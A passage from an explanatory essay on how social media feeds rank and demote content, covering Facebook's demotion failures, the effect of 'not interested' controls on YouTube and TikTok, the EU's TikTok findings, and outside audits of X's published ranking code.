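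Larger cuts would not have helped much. A 90% demotion would still have left 100 million points, and bringing the score down to 300 would have taken a cut of 99.99997%. Multiplying scores by a fixed factor works only if they fall within a fairly narrow range. Facebook could have capped the scores or used an eligibility rule, which works whatever a post's score. Some of its weights were also extremely high. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts until Facebook lowered the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

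A less extreme version of the problem affected more posts. An internal Facebook report from October 2019 warned that demoting harmful content by 90% might not be enough, because other parts of the system amplified some posts hundreds of times. A post amplified 300 times would still have 30 times its original score after such a cut. The report's author feared the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company was making significant improvements and that it was inaccurate to suggest it encouraged bad content.

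Employees also proposed demoting "deep reshares", posts passed on by someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Facebook's data showed that these were spreading false information, and the rule would require no judgment about individual posts and work equally well in every language. Haugen said the company rejected the idea because it would have reduced the amount of content on the site. Osborne said Facebook did use such demotions, but rarely, because they also affected harmless posts.

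Software faults can also disable demotions. In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Outside fact-checkers had already reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly shared false claims, and the feed was supposed to show those posts to fewer people. Instead, views of posts from such accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The feed also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

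The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect before the surge. Better fact-checking could not have prevented this failure, because the ranking system did not act on the fact-checkers' work.

According to an internal report, the failure had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Osborne confirmed that demotion had malfunctioned on five occasions, but said this caused only "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" and had no meaningful long-term impact. He also said the bug had affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion, TechHQ reports. Both accounts could be true if the faulty software handled half of all views but few of those views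 included a post that it should have demoted.

Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a large system, but asked how the public would know about them. An operator can look for this kind of failure without understanding every recommendation. For example, it could demote all but a small random sample of flagged posts and regularly check that the demoted posts reach fewer people. If posts in the two groups began to get similar numbers of views, the engineers would know that demotion had stopped working.

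### When demotion works

The ranking failure is also evidence that demotion normally reduces views. If the fault switched demotion off completely and caused a 30% rise in views, demotion had been reducing views by about 23%. If the fault was only partial, the normal effect was probably larger.

Other internal results from Meta are stronger. The company found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of viral hoaxes by more than 90%, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Around the 2020 US election, Facebook introduced about 30 measures, many of which lowered the threshold for acting on a post or increased the penalties. An employee guessed that the measures had at least halved the violating content people saw, according to *Internal Alarm re Facebook*. The same employee acknowledged that Facebook had also removed and demoted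 harmless posts, as expected from the table of classifier settings. YouTube also reported a large fall in viewing of borderline videos after it began recommending them less.

Facebook also reported in 2021 that hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about five of every 10,000 views. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, credited technology that found such posts and then sent them to reviewers, removed them or reduced their distribution. The drop suggests that the combined system works, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of demotion from that of removal. Such figures also depend on how reviewers label the sample. In late 2025 the measured share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

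Meta has since chosen to demote less content. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and stopped scanning new posts for most violations. It also told its ranking staff to stop penalising misinformation there, according to sources and an internal document obtained by Platformer. Meta planned to have users add notes to misleading posts instead. The notes can give readers more information, but the old system also reduced how many people saw a false claim.

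Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company was demoting too much content that its systems only predicted might break the rules. He said it would drop most of those demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. More than half of Facebook's European appeals involving nudity, violence and drugs succeeded, which supports his argument in those categories. Only 4% of appeals against misinformation demotions succeeded, which gives much less support for ending them. That rate may be low partly because fact-checkers are reluctant to change their verdicts, but it offers little sign that these demotions were unusually error-prone.

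Meta still works with independent fact-checkers in the EU, but in June 2026 it wrote that it was still evaluating whether to keep its European practices (Meta, 2026). In the meantime, it could compare how far the same English-language hoaxes spread in Ireland and the United States. The comparison would be imperfect because the two audiences differ in other ways, but if the hoaxes spread much less in Ireland, that would suggest that demoting them still limits their reach.

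## Does users' feedback change what they are shown?

A user may want to avoid posts that break no rule and make no false claim, such as cooking videos, betting tips or advice on losing weight. Reviewers and fact-checkers don't look for these posts, but most large apps have a "not interested" button for them, and some also let people block a channel from their recommendations or delete a video from their history. These controls are the main way for a user to correct recommendations based on a wrong inference from their behaviour.

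### One click against hours of viewing

A "not interested" click can count for very little under X's published weights. In the August 2026 version, each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, and "not interested" has a weight of −43.2. That weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the viewer will click the button, so it would cancel out three hours of predicted viewing only if the probability were 1. The probability is rarely close to 1. It is usually tiny to begin with, and one click only raises it for similar posts shown to the same person.

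Suppose someone who has spent hours watching diet videos clicks "not interested" on one of them, and the next two candidates are another diet video and a gardening video. Suppose also that the click multiplies by five the model's estimated probability that the viewer would reject the new diet video.

| Part of the score | Diet video before the click | Diet video after the click | Gardening video |
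|---|---|---|---|
| Like (4% chance for each) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Viewing (50, 50 and 20 seconds) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" (0.02%, 0.1% and 0.02%) | −0.009 | −0.043 | −0.009 |
| Total | 0.211 | 0.177 | 0.091 |

The diet video still ranks first by a wide margin, because the model predicts 50 seconds of viewing instead of 20 based on the viewer's history. The gardening video would rank first only if the predicted chance of "not interested" reached about 0.3%, fifteen times its starting value. The published weights don't show how far one click moves that prediction, which depends on the trained model, so a large negative weight doesn't prove that the button works.

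An operator could avoid the problem by turning the click into an eligibility rule that keeps similar posts out of the feed for, say, a month. It would then have to decide whether "similar" means everything about dieting, everything by the same creator, or only near-copies of the rejected video.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in a randomised experiment with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022, *Does This Button Work?*). The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation. Pressing it usually sent YouTube feedback through one of the site's own controls. Randomisation let Mozilla compare these controls with one another and with a control group. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the volunteers' browsers recorded about 568 million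 recommended videos.

Mozilla called a recommendation "bad" if it resembled a video that the same person had already rejected. Research assistants judged the resemblance for some pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model classified the rest. Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking a video prevented 12%, and "not interested" prevented 11%.

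Tubefilter (2022) gives some of the rates behind these percentages: 39% in the control group, 35% after a dislike or "not interested", and 28% after removal from the history. It describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla's *Quantitative study* calculates the rate over pairs of videos, and the pairs in Mozilla's main chart were "high-risk". The 39% therefore doesn't mean that rejected subjects filled two-fifths of anyone's feed, and the differences between the groups are more informative than the rates.

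One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough every week and what it did to her bones. Within a week, YouTube was recommending a video about a father who ate 25 packs of silica gel, and it kept recommending similar medical mishaps for three months. The titles are so alike that the videos probably came from one channel. If so, blocking the channel would have worked much better than removing a single video, but the volunteer would have had to know to choose that control. Many of the 2,758 people in Mozilla's accompanying survey said they relied on trial and error, and one complained that "eventually it always comes back."

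YouTube replied that its systems were working as intended and that Mozilla's report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). This defence has some merit for the dislike button, because a person who dislikes one video about knife sharpening may only have found the presenter tiresome, and Mozilla would count the next knife video as a failure. The defence is weaker for "not interested", which most people would take to apply to more than one video. It also doesn't explain why blocking channels didn't prevent more than half of the bad recommendations, unless most of those came from other channels with similar videos.

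The results are more than four years old, and YouTube has changed its recommender since. They are better evidence of how much the effects of two buttons on the same menu can differ than of what either button does today.

### Clicking and skipping on TikTok

In 2025 *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* noted that most audits had covered search engines and YouTube, few had covered TikTok, and none had covered Instagram or YouTube's short videos.

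*When 'For You' Isn't For You* has since tested TikTok's button with automated accounts on the mobile app. The researchers first gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account searched for the subject, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, watching those on the subject and skipping the others within two seconds. TikTok responded quickly, and cooking made up 44.5% of the feed for an account with that interest, compared with 8.5% for one that skipped everything. Betting also made up 44.5%, compared with 1.5%, and fitness made up 38%.

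The researchers then made copies of a cooking account with the same viewing history and had them behave differently for another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it. For copies that marked every cooking video "not interested", it fell to 4.75%, which was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no known interests.

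The copies that clicked "not interested" had also watched each of those videos first. TikTok was getting opposite signals about the same video, and the click had the stronger effect. This took clicks on only nine or ten videos per account (4.75% of 200). TikTok's button worked much better than YouTube's did in Mozilla's study. But the accounts had watched only a few hundred videos, while a person who has used TikTok for years may have watched hundreds of thousands. The accounts also clicked at every opportunity, which few people would do with a button that TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press.

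The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each subject. In the last stage, some of the accounts that had been rejecting a subject went back to watching videos on it. The researchers called this a relapse if the account then got significantly more videos on the subject than an account that had kept rejecting it.

| Subject | Clicking reduced it more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after clicking |
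|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Clicking usually worked better than skipping, and its effect seems to have lasted longer. Some of the difference in relapses may be because an account can't go back to watching betting videos if TikTok hardly shows it any. That would still be a good outcome for someone trying to stop gambling.

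The researchers warn that their accounts never liked, shared or followed anything and had no new interest to replace the old one. They add that a statistically significant drop may still disappoint a user who expected the subject to disappear.

### Asking in words

Pressing a button doesn't show what someone disliked about a video, but some newer controls let people say so. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the subjects it has inferred for a user's Reels and lets the user type in others to see more or less of. In 2026 its sister app Threads added "Dear Algo". People write a public post asking for more or less of a subject, and the app adjusts their feed for three days.

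Letting people put requests in their own words solves part of the problem with the diet video. Someone can write "no weight-loss advice, but recipes are fine", and a language model that has labelled posts by topic and tone can find the ones that fit. But the operator still has to decide how the request affects the ranking. If it only slightly lowers the scores of posts about weight loss, 50 seconds of expected viewing can outweigh it as easily as it would outweigh a click. If the request acts as a filter, it excludes those posts however long the person used to watch similar ones.

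People may also enjoy using these controls whether or not they work. Researchers could test how much a user's request counts compared with what the user watches by copying an account, making a request about a subject from only one copy, and continuing to watch that subject on both.

### The Commission's findings on "For You"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA through a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a person interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. An official told POLITICO that the Commission had never directly tackled engagement-based recommenders. According to Gulf News' *EU warns TikTok to revamp 'For You' feed over harmful algorithm risks*, an official accepted that the case was aimed at TikTok's business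 model.

In the first part of its findings, the Commission says TikTok did not adequately assess the risk of its algorithm drawing people into such loops, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission thinks this can increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders. When POLITICO asked about radicalisation, an official said the Commission had concentrated on mental health because its evidence there was the strongest.

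The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective. TikTok's measures to vary recommendations don't do enough to reduce how often people see similar videos. Marking a video "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's stated wish to see less of something.

As Engadget quotes it, the Commission wants TikTok to "rely more on users' explicit preferences" and to "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content". It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. In the example with X's weights, removing viewing time would leave the diet video with a score of −0.023 after the click and the gardening video with 0.011, so one click would be enough to reverse their order.

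TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The experiment with copied accounts partly supports TikTok, because clicking "not interested" changed those feeds substantially. It also supports the Commission, because a third of the accounts that had been clicking relapsed once they went back to watching. The two sides may also have different users in mind. Ten clicks can greatly change the feed of a new account with one interest, while a teenager with two years of viewing history might notice no change after ten clicks. TikTok could settle much of this disagreement by publishing data on how feeds change after a click for users with long histories.

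Removing viewing time would also have drawbacks. Many people rarely like or comment on anything, so TikTok would know much less about what they enjoy. Unless it gave stated preferences much more weight, its feed would also depend more on comments and shares, and Facebook's experience with comments was not encouraging.

TikTok can now inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a formal decision and fine TikTok. TikTok could instead offer changes that the Commission accepts, as it did in an earlier case about advertising. That case ended in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against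 TikTok over researchers' access to data (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026) and the protection of minors (July 2026). By November, the Commission had not fined the company in any of these cases.

### The feed that almost nobody chooses

People in the EU who dislike TikTok's recommendations can already switch to a feed without profiling. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users do so, according to an unnamed Commission official cited by POLITICO. The figure spread with the November findings, and Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* and 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* both repeat it with that attribution. Neither article gives a period or explains whether it counts everyone who has tried the option or only those using it at one time. If the figure refers to TikTok's 189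 million monthly users in the EU, it is about 380,000 people.

The 499-to-1 split in favour of personalised feeds may not reflect what users prefer. Most people keep the default setting in any app, and some will not know that there is another. Others may dislike much of their personalised feed but keep it because the alternative is worse. Someone who came to TikTok for obscure woodworking videos, for example, gets little from a list of whatever is popular nearby. A person who wants the same feed with less about dieting also has no reason to switch.

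Mozilla has argued that people should be able to adjust the degree of personalisation as well as switch it off. Take-up of such a setting would be better evidence of what people want, and so would the choices of users who had to pick a feed after a week with each, with no default.

### What people say and what they do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. A platform can argue that revealed preferences are more reliable. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and may claim to want documentaries because it sounds respectable, whereas watching a video takes time. On this view, someone who clicks "not interested" in diet videos and then watches three more has shown what they want.

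*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports one of the best tests of this argument. Milli and colleagues took the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked and chronological feeds and mixed the two sets. They asked the 806 participants whether each tweet's author seemed angry, sad, anxious or happy, and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also asked how partisan it was and whether it attacked the other side. Lastly, they asked whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

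Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so judging by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, they were much less favourable, rating tweets from the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological one. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its tweets left readers with a slightly worse opinion of their political opponents.

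The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then made the feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking.

But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. People who got the feed they asked for would have had a more pleasant one, but would have seen less from those they disagreed with.

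The trade-off may not be inevitable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack opponents, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. The pattern also seems particular to politics. In Facebook research that Milli and colleagues cite, ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did.

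The participants were paid online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time instead of scrolling. Feelings recorded just after reading a tweet may also fade. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking for up to three months did not significantly affect how people felt about their political opponents.

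### Not all behaviour is alike

The argument for revealed preferences treats everything people do as a sign of what they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found large differences between kinds of behaviour. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

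Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the ones that X's algorithm promoted did not (−0.15).

| Correlation with a person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

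People's likes and reposts matched what they said they valued, but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feed that weights replies as heavily as Twitter's did in 2023 learns from arguments and shows people more posts to argue with.

That explanation is plausible but not yet well supported. The data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, which is very few to divide between two parties. In a repeat of the study, the promoted posts matched Republicans' values slightly and still conflicted with Democrats'. X has also since reduced the weight it gives to replies.

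Even so, the two studies weaken the claim that behaviour is the better guide. It may be a good guide when people repost something under their own name, but a poor one when they reply in anger. Neither study measured how long people looked at each post, which is the signal that the Commission wants TikTok to drop. But viewing time is ambiguous for the accounts that relapsed. If someone rejects betting videos for weeks and then watches one to the end, they may have changed their mind or failed to resist. A feed that relies on viewing time will recommend more betting videos in either case. Asking users would at least give those who failed to resist a chance to say no.

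## Can outsiders check what operators say?

Companies produce most of the figures on moderation errors, demotion and user satisfaction themselves, so readers have to trust them to count honestly and choose fair examples. The same would be true if TikTok published data on what a "not interested" click does. Outsiders can check a company's claims by reading its code, if it publishes any, or by running experiments on the feed. They can also read the reports of the auditors that EU law makes the largest platforms hire.

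Outsiders can learn from code that a rule exists, but usually not how much it affects what people see. They can measure effects with experiments, though these rarely identify the rule responsible. Auditors with access to a company's systems could identify a rule and measure its effect, but the first ones to work under the DSA did neither very well.

### Five releases from X

Twitter published much of its feed's code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk wrote that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Critics complained that the release lacked the data needed to understand it (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*). New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) found that important settings and lists of inputs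 were also missing or abstracted.

Musk also said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the public code after that, in July 2023 and September 2025. At one change every two days, the live algorithm would have changed more than 400 times by September 2025. X then published a rewritten system in a separate repository.

| Release | What it added | What was still missing |
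|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code, with ranking weights in a companion file | The trained models, their data and many settings |
| September 2025 | 65,319 lines, including code that uses labels from Grok | Current weights, the models, and Grok's instructions and definitions |
| January 2026 | A rewritten feed built around one large model | The weights, the training data and the final model |
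| May 2026 | A version that outsiders can run, with a small trained model and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | The weights and the full-sized model |
| August 2026 | The weights, more filters, and 10 to 15 times as much code | The full-sized model and the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking |

In January 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land, but the next major one came in May. In July he promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app ran the published code, according to Social Media Today's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*. The August release left out the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking, because X feared that spammers would use them to avoid detection.

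ETV Bharat reports that X gave some outside researchers the code before the August release, and that they trained and ran its ranking model themselves. This is a useful test of whether the code works, but it doesn't show that X's own servers run the same code with the same settings. To check that, reviewers would have to pick real recommendations at random from X's logs, run the recorded inputs through the published software, and see whether each post got the same score.

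Ordinary users got a more limited check, a new page called "Under the Hood" where they can download a file listing any labels that X has put on their account or posts in the past month. X first offered it to a randomly chosen group whose accounts were at least a year old and had posted ten times in that month. Users who suspect a demotion can look for a label, but they have to trust that X's list is complete.

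### Reading the code backwards

Few researchers have audited a platform by reading its source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review that found only one such audit among 176 audits of algorithms, and it covered mobile news apps. Their own audit, from November 2026, examines the code that X released in September 2025. The code has about 615,000 lines, and reading them from start to finish would not reveal which ones matter.

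They instead started with the finished timeline and traced it back through the software. At each step they asked which component had produced a result and which had supplied that component with information, skipping code that the live feed never calls. Each trail ended either inside the release or at a "dead end", their term for something X had not published. They then sorted the components into four tiers.

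| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The reduction for posts from unfollowed accounts, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| Interface only | That a decision takes place and what comes out of it | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
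| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

The parts of the system that outsiders can inspect fully tend to matter least to the order of the feed. In the first section's example of a reply from a paying subscriber, outsiders can be sure that the released software drops the reply after 48 hours, because the limit is written into the code. But they can't fully inspect the model that predicts how the viewer will respond or the database that supplies the subscriber's check-mark status, because both run elsewhere.

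Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, ten of them in the two least inspectable tiers. The dead ends include both ranking models, the system that produces Grok's labels, and the services that measure how well a post fits a viewer's interests. The on/off switches for several features are also missing, so an outsider can't tell which of those features X uses.

The most striking gap is in the ranking weights. The code sets all 30 to 0.0, and the real values are stored outside the release. The formula as published would therefore give every post a score of zero, so it couldn't rank them. The code does limit the range of each weight. For example, a report can only lower a score, and viewing time can only raise it. But 22 of the weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so for most user responses the code doesn't show whether X counts them for or against a post.

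### Labels without definitions

When X switches on the Grok layer, the layer attaches 13 annotations to each post, including labels such as "spam" and "low quality" and a score for "slop". The release doesn't define any of them. Grok generates the annotations, and the rest of the software receives only the results. An auditor can read the filter that removes posts labelled as spam, but can't tell from it which posts get that label or how many are mislabelled.

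A label's name is weak evidence of the criteria for applying it. Bekavac and Mayer point to files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in which a "safety blocklist" of web addresses included the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. Few people would have guessed from the word "safety" that the list contained news sites, though Meta may have had a sensible reason to keep its agent away from them.

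One of X's annotations records whether a post leans left, right or neither. In a code comment, X states that it uses this annotation only for measurement and that it doesn't affect recommendations. The audit supports this for the released code, where no filter, model input or score adjustment uses the annotation. But the software can log how many posts of each kind it showed to each identified viewer. That logging is off by default, and outsiders can't tell from the code whether X has turned it on or what else might read the logs.

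Publishing more code also wouldn't be enough for an auditor to check how Grok labeled a post in the feed. An auditor who had Grok and its instructions could run it again on the same post and get a different label. X stores one set of annotations per post and reuses it, so an auditor checking a past decision would need the stored copy.

### What the check mark still does

Bekavac and Mayer found that the multipliers that raised paying subscribers' scores in 2023 were either absent from the 2025 version or in parts of it that no longer ran. However, the ranking model still receives the post author's check-mark status and could have learned to favour, penalise or ignore it.

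The answer has legal consequences. When the multipliers first came out, the researcher Jonathan Stray suggested that American regulators might require Twitter to label boosted posts as advertisements. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, made a similar argument under the DSA in July 2026. Bekavac and Mayer describe a test that would help settle the facts by switching the author's check mark on and off in matched posts and comparing the scores. X could probably run it in an afternoon, and nobody would have to interpret the model's parameters.

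The audit also nearly led to a false accusation. The files left over from 2023 include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. Nothing in the 2025 feed calls these filters, but someone searching the 2025 release for evidence of unfair treatment would find references to them with their settings missing, which looks suspicious. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 such references and acknowledge that they would have reported mechanisms that X no longer runs if they had not checked which code the live feed could reach.

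That check follows the connections in the published code, which may differ from what X runs. It also leaves out the rewritten system, which appeared after Bekavac and Mayer had started.

### What the weights reveal, and what they don't

The August 2026 release fills the largest gap, at least for the new system, and anyone can now debate whether the rules in its code are wise. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the developer's walkthrough of that code, describes a rule for people who follow each other. When one of them writes an original post, the weight on the other's predicted reply rises from 5 to 20. If the predicted chance of a reply is 2%, it adds 0.40 to the post's score instead of 0.10. The walkthrough also describes a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, with the text of the law in a comment above it.

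Nobody can work out from the code how many more posts by friends people now see. The rule might greatly change one person's feed and have no effect on the feed of someone whose friends rarely post. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes X's Keith Coleman as saying that people can run the ranker outside the company. But they have only a small trained model and no access to the live pool of posts, so they can't reproduce anyone's actual feed.

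### The auditors that platforms hire

Hired auditors can question engineers, look at internal settings and read confidential documents, so they don't have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. Solarova and colleagues studied how auditors used this access in the first audits under the DSA, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The researchers read the public reports by the accounting firms EY (on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram) and KPMG (on TikTok).

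The audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks on matters other than a company's past accounts. Its methods come from financial auditing. An auditor inspects records, questions staff, asks third parties for confirmation, watches a procedure or independently repeats it. These methods suit a recommender much less well than an approval process for invoices. An invoice process that works today will probably work next month, but retraining can change a recommender's behaviour without anyone editing a rule.

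Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors tested the same duty, which is to let users change the options that a recommender offers.

| Platform | What the auditors reported checking |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Recommendations before and after a change of options, which they found had an influence |
| Facebook and Instagram | That the option existed and was easy to reach |
| TikTok | The same duty, but without enough evidence to judge the whole period |

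The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the two apps have different users and habits. Meta may use much of the same software for both, so some overlap is reasonable. But confirming that a menu exists doesn't show that it does anything. Even YouTube's stronger test left out how much the controls influenced recommendations. In Mozilla's experiment, one of YouTube's controls worked about four times as well as another, though both would count as having an influence.

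KPMG was more candid, writing that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to TikTok's recommenders and so could not determine whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the period. TikTok therefore received a negative conclusion. The other platforms received positive conclusions, though Solarova and colleagues considered the evidence for them no better.

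Auditors have an incentive to check less and express no doubt. A firm that checks thoroughly and admits what it couldn't establish produces a worse result for its client, and the client chooses and pays the auditor.

Auditors also tested other duties unevenly. Platforms must not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors reported that its system distinguished adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but gave no error rate. Meta's auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age users had entered themselves, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. Meta did stop showing advertisements to users it identified as minors.

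The public reports leave out confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough work. Solarova and colleagues also looked at only four reports, all from the first year of a new kind of audit, and auditors have had time to improve. The Commission could require audit reports to include a few numbers, such as how much a feed changes when a user selects an option and how many times the auditor repeated the measurement.

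### Test accounts

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users with automated accounts, like those that tested TikTok's "not interested" button. To check the rule on advertising to minors, for instance, an auditor could give accounts registered to 15-year-olds different interests and see whether the accounts received different advertisements. Software can repeat the test every week, which would catch a fault that appeared after an annual inspection.

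Test accounts are good at isolating one cause at a time, but they rarely rule out every explanation except one. During the 2024 US presidential election, researchers used them to study what X showed new accounts and found that the default timelines leaned right. The accounts had no history, so past behaviour could not explain the lean. It might still have come from the ranking weights, what other users were sharing, or a larger supply of right-leaning posts.

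They also imitate people poorly, because they have short histories, no friends and no opinions to change. Platforms' terms often forbid them, and the results go out of date. Earlier researchers managed to audit explanations that TikTok attached to its videos, but some of these had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote about them.

A company might also recognise an auditor's test accounts and treat them differently. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. No one has shown that a social media company has done the same, but an auditor who relied only on test accounts would have trouble noticing. Comparing the test accounts' feeds with feeds that real users have agreed to share would make such cheating much harder.

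### Experiments with real users

Researchers need volunteers to learn what a feed does to people. The simplest design uses the choice X already offers between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one. In an experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026, researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Social sciences* (2026), the experiment involved nearly 5,000 people, and turning on the "For You" feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction.

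The shift was modest and concerned current issues. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They did not become significantly more likely to call themselves Republicans, or more hostile to the other party.

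Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The researchers think the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts people follow, so they kept seeing those activists' posts after the switch.

If an algorithm has already changed whom people follow, switching it off for a few weeks may make little difference, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it never had any influence. For the same reason, switching to a chronological feed may not fully free users from the algorithm's influence.

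A comparison between two whole feeds can't show which posts were responsible for an effect, because the feeds differ in many ways. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, researchers led by Tiziano Piccardi changed one thing at a time, without X's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension for ten days. Whenever they opened their feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which picked out those expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions. The extension then moved these posts up or down before the page appeared.

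On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of them ended up about two points warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds had stayed the same, and those who saw more ended up about two points colder. Two points is small for one person, but the researchers compared it to about three years of change in the American population.

The experiment shows that this kind of post changes how people feel, at least for a while. It can't show how much of this content X's algorithm adds, although Milli and colleagues' results suggest that the 2023 ranking promoted hostile posts. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, while many people read X on their phones. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

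The method may matter more for oversight than the two points do. The researchers tested a different ranking on real people without the company's permission and without knowing how its model worked. A regulator could commission the same kind of test to find out whether a proposed change would help.

### The Facebook experiment and the emergency measures

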